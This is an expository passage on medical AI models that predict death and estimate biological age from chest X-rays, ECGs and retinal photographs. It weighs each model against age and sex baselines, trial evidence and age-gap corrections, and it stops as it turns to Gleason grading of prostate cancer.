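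In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined 20 methods for finding shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise an image. They tested 12 of them on artificial data, and three gave a positive result every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false positives but would have missed a weak shortcut that only five detected. On real chest X-rays, several methods found traces of patients' sex, age and race. As in the beer study, these traces show what a model could use, but researchers need a further test to learn whether its predictions depend on them.

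## Death predicted from chest X-rays and ECGs that doctors read as normal

Death is one of the most reliable outcome labels in medicine. Registries record it, and unlike pain, it doesn't depend on a patient's own rating. But many things predict death, including age, smoking, known disease and signs of how the patient was treated, such as the use of a portable scanner. A model can therefore predict death well without finding anything doctors don't already know. The data on two early models, one for chest X-rays and one for ECGs, rule this out to different degrees.

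### CXR-Risk

*Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (Lu, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes CXR-Risk, a network that uses a single chest X-ray to estimate a person's chance of dying within 12 years. The paper points out that doctors may read thousands of chest X-rays but rarely find out what happened to those people ten years later, so they have little chance to learn which minor features matter.

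The X-rays came from an American cancer screening trial of people aged 55 to 74 who had no symptoms. The researchers developed the network on 85,748 X-rays from 41,856 participants and held out another 10,464 participants for testing. They also tested it on 5,493 heavy smokers from a second trial, the National Lung Screening Trial. The network received only the image, without the person's age, sex or medical history.

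Lu and colleagues sorted the network's scores into five groups, using cut-offs from the development data. The lowest group corresponds to the bottom quarter of scores, and the highest to the top 5%. The hazard ratios in the table compare each group with the lowest, adjusted for nine findings that radiologists had recorded and ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking and diabetes.

| Risk group | Died, first trial (12 years) | Adjusted hazard ratio | Died, second trial (6 years) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
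|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3.8% | 1 | 2.7% | 1 |
| Low | 7.8% | 1.4 | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 1.7 | 6.7% | 1.7 |
| High | 24.9% | 2.6 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| Very high | 53.0% | 4.8 | 33.9% | 7.0 |

Before adjustment, the hazard ratios for the highest group were 18.3 and 15.2, so the findings and risk factors account for much, but not all, of the difference in deaths. The test included both normal and visibly abnormal X-rays, but adjusting for the radiologists' findings serves the same purpose as testing only on normal ones.

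### A large hazard ratio and a small gain in AUC

The AUCs are less impressive. In the first trial, the radiologists' findings alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.58, and adding the network's score raised this to 0.74. But the ten self-reported risk factors alone reached 0.76, and the network's score alone reached 0.75. Adding the score to the risk factors and findings combined raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 in the first trial and from 0.70 to 0.73 in the second.

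The gains can be this small despite a hazard ratio of 4.8 because the two measures compare different people. The hazard ratio compares the highest group with the lowest, which together contain only 29% of the participants in the first trial. The AUC compares everyone who died with everyone who survived, and most of those people had scores in between. Only 250 of the 1,402 deaths were in the highest group. The score is therefore most useful for identifying a few people at very high risk, and adds little to a questionnaire for everyone else.

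### What CXR-Risk may detect

Lu and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the score. These were often the heart and aorta. In other images, the network responded to the outline of the breasts, waist and chest wall, which reflects age, sex and build. One man in the highest-risk group had wires in his breastbone from an earlier heart operation. His doctors already knew about the operation, so a network could use the wires to predict death without giving them new information.

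After adjustment, the highest-scoring group in the first trial had 11.1 times the lowest-scoring group's rate of death from lung cancer, 27.5 times its rate from respiratory illness and 3.6 times its rate from cardiovascular illness. Lu and colleagues concluded that the network measures general health rather than mainly detecting lung cancer.

Some of the remaining association probably reflects risk factors that the researchers measured only roughly. They recorded smoking as current, former or never, but a person who smoked two packs a day for 40 years is at much greater risk than one who smoked lightly, and the lungs and blood vessels may show the difference. As with the rough heat ratings in the ice cream example, the network could improve its predictions by measuring a known risk more precisely. That would still help a doctor whose patient cannot remember how much they smoked.

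The care process is a less likely explanation here than in hospital data. Participants had their X-rays standing up, at visits scheduled by the trial, and nobody ordered an X-ray because a participant looked ill, so a network could not learn to recognise portable scanners or urgent requests. The dates of the X-rays may have had some influence. The first trial enrolled people from 1993 to 2001 and followed them for at most 13 years, to the end of 2009, so it had less time to record deaths among people who joined late. But the hazard ratios allow for differences in follow-up, and the second trial enrolled everyone within two years, so dates can hardly explain its results.

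### Death within a year, predicted from an ECG

An ECG machine records the heart's voltage from 12 angles, usually for ten seconds. In *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, Raghunath and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict from such recordings whether a patient would die within a year. They used 1,169,662 ECGs that a large health system had collected from 253,397 patients over 34 years. The network's AUC was 0.88 on 168,914 held-out patients, 14,207 of whom died within a year.

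The AUC was still 0.85 among ECGs that a physician had read as normal, and this result attracted the most attention. An earlier version of the work, *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), used about 1.8 million ECGs and reached an AUC of 0.85 overall and 0.84 among those read as normal.

The network adds information beyond the physician's reading, because everyone in this group was read as normal. But a normal reading is easy to improve on as a predictor of death. It means that the heart's rhythm and electrical conduction look healthy, and the patient may still be 85 years old or have advanced cancer.

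Age alone can produce a high AUC among people with normal ECGs. Suppose 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people have normal ECGs, and 2 of the young and 40 of the old die within a year. A network that detects only whether a person is young or old would have an AUC of 0.73. Networks can estimate age from an ECG, and other researchers have expressed a patient's risk of death as an age. An AUC for normal ECGs should therefore be compared with the AUC for age and sex in the same patients.

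### The survey of cardiologists

Raghunath and colleagues also tested whether cardiologists could see what the network had found. They showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of normal ECGs, each pair from two patients matched for age and sex. One patient in each pair had died within a year, and the cardiologists had to choose which one.

The cardiologists chose correctly in 55% to 68% of pairs. Someone guessing on 401 pairs would usually score between 45% and 55%, so the lowest score is barely distinguishable from chance. After studying 240 other pairs with the outcomes marked, the cardiologists took the test again and scored between 50% and 75%.

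The survey's design favored the network over the cardiologists. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* reports that the pairs came from cases the network had classified correctly and with confidence, so the network was guaranteed a score of 100%. This selection excluded any patient whose death a cardiologist could have foreseen but the network missed. A fair comparison would score both the cardiologists and the network on random pairs of the same age and sex.

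The network must have responded to something in the traces besides age and sex. If its prediction depended only on those, two matched patients would receive the same score, and the researchers could not have found hundreds of pairs with confident and opposite predictions. But because they kept only correct predictions, the survey doesn't measure how often this other information leads to a correct one.

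The results are good evidence that the differences are hard to see, but they do not prove that people cannot learn to see them. One cardiologist scored 75% after practice, so part of the pattern is probably visible. Also, 240 examples are very few compared with the million or more that the network had.

### ECG models compared with age and sex

In *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, Lukyanenko, Mayourian and colleagues (2024) found 14 earlier studies that had trained networks on more than 25,000 ECGs to predict death. Fewer than half had compared the network with a simpler method. To make that comparison, the researchers built 554 models of their own, using two public collections of ECGs and one from a children's hospital.

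They measured performance by concordance, which resembles AUC but accounts for when people died. For each death, it counts how often the model had given the person who died a higher risk than the people still being followed. The table shows results for their best type of network and for the best models that used only age and sex.

| Source of the ECGs | Age and sex only | ECG only | ECG, age and sex |
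|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care in Brazil | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| A hospital in Boston | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In Brazil, where patients ranged widely in age and only 3.6% died during follow-up, a network given the whole ECG predicted death hardly better than two facts from the patient's file did. In Boston, the ECG added much more. Many patients there were acutely ill, and age does little to predict which of several sick 70-year-olds will die.

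More than half of the Boston gain over age and sex alone was possible without a network that reads the raw trace. A model reached 0.73 using age, sex and measurements that ECG machines already print, such as the time between heartbeats and the duration of each phase of the beat.

When few people die, concordance can understate what the ECG adds. Lukyanenko and colleagues also calculated average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all cut-offs. For death within a year, adding the ECG to age and sex raised average precision from 0.04 to 0.07 in Brazil and from 0.25 to 0.45 in Boston. Flagging people at random would give 0.01 in Brazil and 0.15 in Boston. Even in Brazil, the ECG helped find the few people at highest risk, as the X-ray did in the screening trials.

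Concordance fell by 0.03 to 0.24 when the researchers tested a network on patients from another source, and networks trained on hospital patients did badly in Brazilian primary care. A model trained in Boston on only age and sex reached a concordance of 0.79 in Brazil, as good as a typical ECG-only network trained on Brazilian patients. Lukyanenko and colleagues suggest retraining each model on local data. The drop is consistent with the networks having partly learned how ill the patients in one kind of clinic tend to be.

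### Illness outside the heart

An ECG can also reflect illness that began outside the heart. Fever, bleeding, pain and breathlessness speed up the heart, and abnormal salt levels in the blood change the shape of the trace.

In *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* (2025), Su, Chen and colleagues studied 11,508 visits to a Taiwanese emergency department in which patients had two ECGs and then went home. Their network predicted death within 90 days with an AUC of 0.79 from the first ECG and 0.83 from the last one before discharge. Of the 88 deaths whose causes they describe, only 13 were cardiac, while 27 were from lung disease and 26 from cancer.

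Su and colleagues suggest that the later ECG was more informative because the stress of the emergency had passed and treatment had taken effect. This explanation fits a model that measures a patient's general condition. Doctors can do less with a warning from such a model, because a high score does not indicate which organ is failing. Most warnings also concern people who will survive, since 3.9% of patients rated high-risk from their first ECG died within 90 days, compared with 0.3% of those rated low-risk.

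### Several ECGs and the time between them

*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality* (Tsaban, Harari and colleagues, June 2026) describes a model that uses a patient's current ECG and the two before it to predict death. The study had data on 13,417 patients over 50 at one Israeli hospital, all with at least two earlier ECGs. About a third died during follow-up, most of them within a year.

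| Information given to the model | AUC for death within a year |
|---|---|
| Twelve clinical variables, including age and sex | 0.75 |
| One ECG | 0.77 |
| One ECG, age and sex | 0.80 |
| One ECG and all twelve clinical variables | 0.81 |
| Three ECGs, the time between them, age and sex | 0.84 |
| Three ECGs, the time between them and all twelve clinical variables | 0.84 |

The clinical variables, mostly yes-or-no entries such as diabetes, heart failure and aspirin use, added almost nothing once the model had the ECG, age and sex. Tsaban and colleagues take this to mean that the ECG already reflects the physical effects of these conditions. If so, the ECG partly replaces the medical history, and a doctor who knows the history well would gain less from the score than the AUC suggests. But the variables were also crude, since a record of heart failure does not show how severe it is, while an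 ECG might.

The researchers argue that earlier ECGs help because they capture changes in the patient's heart, but most of the gain may have come from the timing of the ECGs. When the researchers removed the time between ECGs, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.81, about the same as with a single ECG and the clinical variables. Doctors are usually worried about a patient who has three ECGs in a week, just as they were about patients who had blood tests at 4 a.m. in the Boston study of laboratory tests. The AUC comparison is imprecise, because the test set had only 2,013 patients and the 95% confidence interval for the best model ran from 0.82 to 0.86.

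Current ECG models predict death slightly better than age and sex do in primary care, and much better in hospitals. Nobody has yet measured how much of the hospital advantage comes from signs that a careful doctor would miss and how much from illness that the doctor already knows about. A trial can avoid that question by testing whether patients live longer when their doctors see the prediction.

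### The Taiwanese alert trial

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan, who were randomly assigned to two groups. In the intervention group, the physician received an AI report on the patient's ECG, and a warning if the predicted risk of death was above the 95th percentile for earlier patients. In the control group, the same model scored the ECGs but physicians did not see the results.

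Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of one death for every 143 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the result was barely statistically significant.

Nearly all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, put the reduction in this group at 7 deaths per 100 patients. About a tenth of the patients had high-risk ECGs, so this is consistent with the overall reduction of 0.7 per 100.

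Physicians who received a warning gave their patients more intensive care. According to Topol, the alert typically led to a transfer to the intensive care unit and made staff more aware of the risk. Lin and colleagues could not establish which of these changes prevented deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% of the control group, though these figures rest on perhaps 20 deaths in all. The difference of 2.2 per 100 is less than a third of the overall reduction of 7 deaths per 100, so most of the patients whom the alert apparently saved would have died of something other than heart disease.

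The same physicians treated patients in both groups, so the alerts may have made them more watchful with everyone, which would shrink the difference. Patients with alerts may also have taken intensive care beds that control patients would otherwise have had, which would enlarge it.

### What the alert's effect proves about the prediction

The evidence for the model's predictions comes from the control group, where no alert could affect outcomes. Patients in that group with high-risk ECGs died at a much higher rate than others, even after adjustment for age and sex. They were also more likely to die of cancer and sepsis, so this model too detects more than heart disease.

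The lower mortality in the intervention group shows that the score, the message and the physicians' response worked as a package, but not that the ECG contained anything the physicians could not have known. Lin and colleagues found that the score was most closely related to age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a standard score based on vital signs. Among higher-risk patients, the most important factors were heart rate and the warning score, both of which hospital staff already measure. The alert may have worked largely by making a busy physician look again at a patient whose vital signs were already abnormal.

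Only high-risk patients triggered warning messages, so any effect of the messages had to appear among them. The concentration of the benefit in that group therefore doesn't show whether the ECG model chose the right patients. To test that, researchers would need a third group whose physicians received equally prominent alerts based on vital signs or age.

Some evidence suggests that such alerts can work without an ECG. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews a warning system based on vital signs, laboratory results and medical history, which 19 American hospitals introduced one after another. Nurses checked the scores remotely and called a rapid response team when necessary. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals that had the system than at those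 still waiting for it. The comparison was not randomized, so the hospitals that introduced the system first may have differed in other ways.

A trial that found no benefit would not have proved the model's predictions wrong either, because doctors may ignore an accurate prediction or have no treatment that helps.

### Whether another trial has repeated the result

No later trial appears to have done so. Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to May 31, 2026 for studies of AI systems that doctors had used to care for adults in general medicine. The Taiwanese trial was the only randomized trial they found with death as its primary outcome, and they judged its risk of bias to be low. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 trials in cardiology and found that AI improved the speed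 and efficiency of care more often than survival or other clinical outcomes.

The closest thing to a second test is the same Taiwanese group's trial of a different alert, which warned physicians when an ECG suggested that a patient's heart was pumping weakly (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). Among 13,631 hospital patients, the alert raised the share newly diagnosed with this condition from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths within 30 days hardly differed, at 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). The trial was not designed to detect a difference in deaths, and 30 days may be too short for the effect of treatment to show.

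That trial also had weaknesses that the earlier one did not. Tsai and colleagues assigned patients by their medical record numbers, which staff could see, and they changed the definition of the main outcome. Taj and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

Other hospitals cannot simply repeat the first trial, because the model is proprietary. Lin and colleagues have published the code for training a similar model, but not the trained model itself. Their institution has licensed the algorithm to the manufacturer Quanta Computer, and many of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

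## Biological age estimated from ECGs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays

To train a network to predict death, researchers need data on people they have followed for years. Nearly every medical record contains the patient's age, so some researchers train networks to estimate age instead. If the network estimates an age of 60 from a 50-year-old's ECG, they take the extra ten years, called the age gap, as a sign that the heart has aged faster than usual. Other researchers train a network on deaths and express the predicted risk as an age.

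Researchers call both results biological age, meaning how far the body has declined rather than how long ago the person was born. A person's actual age is neither an expert label nor an outcome label, and it can be known accurately without a network.

### ECG age

In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed a neural network to estimate age and sex, using ECGs from 499,727 Mayo Clinic patients, and tested it on 275,056 others. Its age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average. Among 100 patients whose ECGs spanned at least 20 years, those whose estimated age was more than seven years above their actual age more often had high blood pressure, coronary disease or a weakly pumping heart.

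*Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) linked ECGs from 1.56 million Brazilian patients to death records. Among 218,169 held-out patients, the average error in estimated age was 8.4 years. Patients whose ECG age was more than 8 years above their actual age died at 1.79 times the rate of those whose ECG age was within 8 years of it (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 1.90, adjusted for age and sex). Those whose ECG age was more than 8 years below their actual age died at 0.78 times the rate of the same comparison group. Adjusting for high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking hardly changed either figure.

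The gap also predicted death among the 80,679 patients with normal ECGs, with hazard ratios of 1.53 for a high ECG age and 0.66 for a low one. In a separate group of about 14,000 public servants, the results for all ECGs were similar. Among the public servants with normal ECGs, neither ratio was significant after adjustment for risk factors, but only 19 people with a high ECG age had died.

Lima and colleagues also showed three doctors 134 pairs of ECGs from people of the same age, one with a high ECG age and one with a low one. The doctors' majority vote was no better than chance at picking the ECG with the higher ECG age. The study scored the votes against the network's own estimates, so the result suggests that doctors cannot see what the network responds to, but it does not show that those estimates are right.

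### Retinal age

The retina, at the back of the eye, is one of the few places where a camera can photograph blood vessels directly. In *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker for mortality risk*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate age using retinal photographs from 11,052 healthy participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then tested whether age gaps were associated with later deaths among 35,913 other participants.

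The average error in estimating age from retinal photographs was 3.55 years, about half that of the ECG networks. Each additional year by which retinal age exceeded actual age was associated with a 2% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.02, 1.00 to 1.03). This gap did not significantly predict death from cardiovascular disease or cancer, the causes one might expect ageing to affect most. In an earlier analysis of the same study, *Retinal Age as a Predictive Biomarker for Mortality Risk* (2020), the risk rose substantially only when the gap exceeded 3.71 years.

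### Why the signal lies in the network's errors

The age gap is the network's error in estimating a person's age. If a network estimated everyone's age perfectly, every gap would be zero, and its estimates would contain no information about health beyond age. Researchers who use the gap therefore depend on the network's errors being related to health.

We can write the estimate as

estimated age = actual age + h + e

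Here h is the part of the error that reflects the person's health, and e is the rest, such as the effect of a blurred photograph. Training reduces the total error without distinguishing between the two.

Suppose h and e are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 years. The correlation between the gap and h is then 0.45. If better cameras halve e, the correlation rises to 0.71. If the network instead learns to ignore signs of disease, so that h is halved, the correlation falls to 0.24. Both changes make the network's age estimates more accurate, but only the first makes the gap a better measure of health.

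### Why old patients look young and young patients look old

When a person's age is hard to predict, a network can reduce its average error by predicting closer to the average age in its training data. This makes its estimates too low for old people and too high for young people, even if they are typical for their age. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age* reports this pattern in patients with normal hearts.

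The effect can be large. In Attia and colleagues' study, the patients' average age was 58.6 and the network's R² was 0.7. If its estimates are as accurate as that R² allows, they rise by only 0.7 years, on average, for each year of actual age. The average estimate for an 80-year-old is then 58.6 + 0.7 × 21.4 = 73.6, a gap of −6.4 years, and for a 40-year-old it is 45.6, a gap of +5.6 years.

In the Brazilian study, patients with a high ECG age were actually 42 on average, compared with 51 for all held-out patients. Lima and colleagues suggest that older people with a high ECG age had already died and so were missing from the data. The model's tendency to estimate ages too close to the average would produce the same pattern even if nobody had died.

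### Correcting the gap

A common correction, used in *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence*, a study of children's brains, starts by fitting a line to the training data:

gap = α × actual age + β

Researchers then subtract the gap that the line predicts for a person of that age. The other common method, described in *Brain age has limited utility as a biomarker for capturing fluid cognition*, fits a line to the estimates themselves and rescales them:

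estimated age = β₀ + β₁ × actual age

corrected age = (estimated age − β₀) / β₁

In the ECG example, α is −0.3, β₁ is 0.7, and β and β₀ are both 17.6. The table applies both corrections to four imaginary patients.

| Actual age | Estimated age | Uncorrected gap | Gap after subtracting | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45.6 | +5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 43.0 | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.7 |
| 80 | 73.6 | −6.4 | 0 | 0 |
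| 80 | 77.0 | −3.0 | +3.4 | +4.9 |

An 80-year-old with an estimated age of 77 appears to have a young heart before correction and an old one afterwards. Correction changes how many years older or younger the heart appears, but not how people of the same age rank. Adjusting for actual age when predicting death, as Lima and colleagues did, solves most of the same problem.

Correction can also make a useless network look accurate, because the corrected estimate contains the person's actual age. Only the uncorrected estimates can show how accurate a network is. If a network estimated 58.6 for everyone, whatever their ECG showed, the line would predict a gap of −21.4 for an 80-year-old, and subtracting that gap from the estimate would give a corrected age of exactly 80. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* cites a proof that, after a correction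 of this kind, the correlation with actual age stays above about 0.87 even if the scans contain no information about age.

### Whether more accurate age models predict death better

Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, trained epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, on between 335 and 12,710 samples. They then tested whether the gap between estimated and actual age predicted death in two groups of older Scots. With more training data, the clocks became more accurate but their gaps predicted death less well. The most accurate clock had hazard ratios of 1.08 (0.91 to 1.27) and 1.00 (0.79 to 1.28) in the two groups, and neither was statistically significant. Two older, less accurate clocks had ratios of 1.09 to 1.19, all statistically significant.

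This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues built another clock from the same data with a different statistical method. Its ratios, 1.20 and 1.25, were as high as those of the older clocks, though neither was significant. More accurate clocks produce smaller gaps, which makes any link with death harder to measure precisely. The older clocks also partly reflected the mix of white cells in the blood, and adjusting for that mix left three of their four results no longer significant.

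Brain scans provide clearer evidence of a trade-off, although for disease rather than death. In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) compared a simple linear model with two large neural networks, using scans from 46,381 people. The linear model estimated age least accurately, but its gap between estimated and actual age differed most between patients and matched healthy people. Simplifying the model beyond the point that was best for estimating age increased this difference further.

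Schulz and colleagues argue that a model trained to estimate age relies mostly on features that are nearly the same in everyone of a given age. Features that vary more among people of the same age, such as total grey matter volume, are less useful for estimating age but often more useful for detecting disease.

The ECG and retinal studies do not show a consistent trade-off. Among the Brazilian public servants, the network's average error was 8.4 years. Their ages had a standard deviation of 9 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of only about 7 years. Yet those with a high ECG age died at 1.75 times the rate of the others.

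Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, reported a more accurate retinal network, with an average error of 2.85 years in 71,343 UK Biobank participants. Its age gap also predicted death from any cause and new cases of cancer, dementia and cardiovascular disease, with hazard ratios from 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation. Part of the gain in accuracy came from averaging several photographs of the same person, which reduces e without affecting h.

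*A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* found no overall relationship between accuracy and usefulness across ten studies, so average error in years is a poor way to choose between biological clocks.

### Clocks trained on deaths

CXR-Age is a neural network designed to predict death from chest X-rays. Its developers first trained it to estimate people's actual age from more than 100,000 X-rays, then trained it further on deaths in the same American screening trial that provided the data for CXR-Risk. The first stage could teach the network what ageing looks like before it learned from the scarcer records of deaths.

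*Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs* (Raghu and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of CXR-Age on 40,967 other participants in that trial and 5,414 heavy smokers in a second one. In the first trial, each five-year increase in CXR-Age multiplied the death rate by 2.26, compared with 1.77 for five years of actual age.

That comparison does not prove CXR-Age is the better predictor, because a hazard ratio per five years depends on how spread out the scale is. A score equal to half a person's actual age would have a ratio of 3.13 (1.77²) without adding any information. Better evidence is that CXR-Age significantly improved predictions that already used actual age, risk factors and radiologists' findings.

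Research on DNA also favours training on health outcomes. *Integrative analysis of clinical and epigenetic biomarkers of mortality* compared four epigenetic clocks. After adjustment for age, sex and clinical risk factors, only GrimAge, which was designed to predict mortality, still predicted death. The other clocks were two trained on actual age and PhenoAge, which was based on age and clinical measurements.

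Like any mortality model, a clock trained on deaths can learn from known illness or traces of care. Its estimates can also be too close to the average. In *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026) applied CXR-Age to X-rays taken before heart procedures in 1,269 Munich patients. Patients having an aortic valve replaced through a catheter were 80.2 years old on average, but CXR-Age's estimates for them averaged 74.2. The other patients averaged 65.4, and their estimates averaged 67.6. The older group was not unusually healthy, since a standard surgical score gave them a higher risk of death than the others.

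### What could show that an estimated age is right

No expert can say that a 60-year-old's heart is really 67. The closest human judgment is perceived age, meaning how old a person looks. *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* cites studies showing that people who look older than they are have higher mortality, but those studies averaged the guesses of more than ten medical professionals for each face.

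Death rates provide a more objective test. If a biological age of 67 can be taken literally, people with that estimate should die at the same rate as typical 67-year-olds. In the American screening trial, each year of actual age raised the death rate by about 12% (a ratio of 1.77 per five years). In Zhu's study, each year of retinal age gap raised it by 2%, about as much as two months of actual ageing. The studies' populations and adjustments differ, but hardly enough to explain a sixfold difference.

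ECG age also overstates ageing. If the death rate rises 12% with each year of age, eight extra years would multiply it by 2.5, but Brazilian patients whose ECG age exceeded their real age by more than eight years had a ratio of only 1.79. CXR-Age understates ageing, since each extra year of it raised the death rate by about 18%. All three estimates predict death, but a year on any of them does not equal an ordinary year of ageing.

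A clock trained on deaths can be recalibrated to pass this test by converting each person's predicted risk of death into the age at which the average person has that risk. If the death rate rises 12% with each year of age, someone with twice the death rate of their peers would count as six years older. The same conversion would work for a retinal age gap, but most gaps would then shrink to a few months. Even a clock that passed would be accurate only about mortality, and ageing also affects memory, strength and sight.

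### Agreement between networks

Some researchers seek reassurance by checking whether models agree. In *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability*, Panthalanickal Vijayakumar, Wilsgaard and colleagues (2026) applied three ECG networks, one trained in the United States and two in the Netherlands, to the same 7,108 Norwegians. The networks' age estimates correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.88.

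Some of that agreement comes from all three networks tracking actual age. But the published correlations imply that the estimates still correlate at about 0.7 to 0.75 among people of the same age, so the networks must be responding to many of the same features. They also all use the same recording, so a badly placed electrode or a passing fever could skew all three estimates, just as several radiologists can miss the same lesion.

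The networks agree much less closely on individuals. Two networks' estimates for the same ECG could differ by about 9 years in either direction, even after allowing for their average difference. That is more than the 7 or 8 years researchers have used to classify a heart as old. Panthalanickal Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that, without a gold standard, they cannot say which network is right when two disagree. The networks' estimates predicted death about equally well when combined with actual age (concordances of 0.753 to 0.756).

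### Repeat tests and illness

The gap between ECG age and actual age sometimes changed quickly in the patients Attia and colleagues followed. One young woman's ECG age jumped when she had a blood clot in the lung and then heart failure, and returned to her actual age once she had recovered. A measure of accumulated ageing should change slowly, so these changes fit a measure of present illness better.

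Another patient had several heart attacks and, at 54, received a heart from a 16-year-old donor. His ECG age fell to 50, and fell further after he lost weight and no longer needed drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. The estimate therefore depended on more than the age of the heart muscle. These are individual cases, but most of the 17 patients whose ECG age followed their actual age least closely had major illnesses during follow-up.

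A low estimated age does not always indicate good health. *Artificial Intelligence–Derived Electrocardiographic Age Predicts Mortality in Adults With Congenital Heart Disease* found higher mortality among patients whose ECG age was far above or far below their actual age. A heart with an unusual structure can produce an ECG unlike those of healthy people at any age.

Retinal age has been more stable in the limited data available. *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases* reports average errors of 3.00 and 3.42 years at two visits in a Japanese study. The gap between retinal age and actual age widened more in people who developed high blood pressure or high cholesterol between visits. This is expected of a measure of vascular health, but it does not show that the change reflected ageing.

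### Image quality and new populations

Features unrelated to ageing can also affect the estimate. Trofimova and colleagues found that one of the genetic variants most strongly linked to the retinal age gap was in *OCA2*, a gene that affects eye colour. They suggest that pigmentation or brightness may influence the network. They also excluded poor-quality photographs, which probably removed some people with disease, because some eye conditions make it harder to take a clear photograph.

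When the researchers applied the network to 4,757 people in Rotterdam, it underestimated their ages by 1.9 years on average. They list several possible reasons: the Dutch participants were slightly older, the cameras differed, or the participants' retinas were healthier. Someone testing a cancer detector in a new city could check its answers against biopsies, but biological age has no equivalent check to show whether low estimates come from a healthier population or a different camera.

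The ECG networks had the same problem in Norway, where their average estimates were 3 to 6 years too low. A fixed cut-off of 8 years would therefore label fewer Norwegians as having old hearts, whatever their health. Most participants in both retinal cohorts were of white European ancestry, so the results may not apply to other groups.

Correlation with age is a poor measure of how well a network transfers to new datasets. *Oral Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society* includes a study in which one ECG model's correlation with age ranged from 0.83 to 0.53 across four datasets. Correlation falls when the people in a dataset are close in age, even if the model's errors stay the same size. The average error of Lima and colleagues' model was almost identical in their held-out patients and the public servants, but R² fell from 0.71 to 0.32.

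### Added value and use in care

A clock can be useful without being a true measure of age if it improves predictions based on the risk factors doctors already record. In Trofimova's study, adding the retinal age gap to age, smoking, blood pressure and other standard factors improved the prediction of death, but for most other outcomes the improvement in concordance was small and not significant. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* reports that adding the ECG age gap to a Norwegian risk score improved its predictions of heart attack and stroke.

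The Munich results look stronger but are based on very few deaths. CXR-Age predicted death within 30 days of a catheter valve replacement with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the surgical score EuroSCORE II. Only seven of those patients died, and actual age alone had an AUC of 0.88, which was not significantly worse than CXR-Age. Among the other patients, a different surgical score had a higher AUC than CXR-Age (0.95 against 0.87).

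All these studies observed patients without changing their care. The Taiwanese alert trial did change care, but it warned doctors about the risk of death and didn't give them an age gap. Lima and colleagues argue that patients would find an ECG age easier to understand than a probability, and they call for research on using it alongside existing risk calculators. Doctors would first have to decide which age to report. The same ECG could be used to tell the 80-year-old in the last row of the table that their heart is three years younger than they are, three years older or five years older.

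## Cancer models judged by what the cancer later did

Later events can confirm or refute a pathologist's grade for a tumour, whereas nobody can check an estimated biological age against a true one. Doctors grade prostate cancers to judge how dangerous they are, so comparing the grades with later deaths tests how well doctors make that judgment. In breast screening, the main alternatives to a model are risk scores calculated from a woman's history.

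### Gleason grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system, which dates from 1966. They look at the tumour under a microscope and classify its growth on a scale from pattern 3, which still forms recognisable glands, to pattern 5, which has lost that structure. The mix of patterns determines the patient's Grade Group, from 1 to 5. A tumour that is entirely pattern 3 belongs to group 1, and one that is entirely pattern 4 belongs to group 4. Many prostate cancers never cause harm, and the grade helps doctors decide whether to monitor a tumour or treat it with surgery or radiation.

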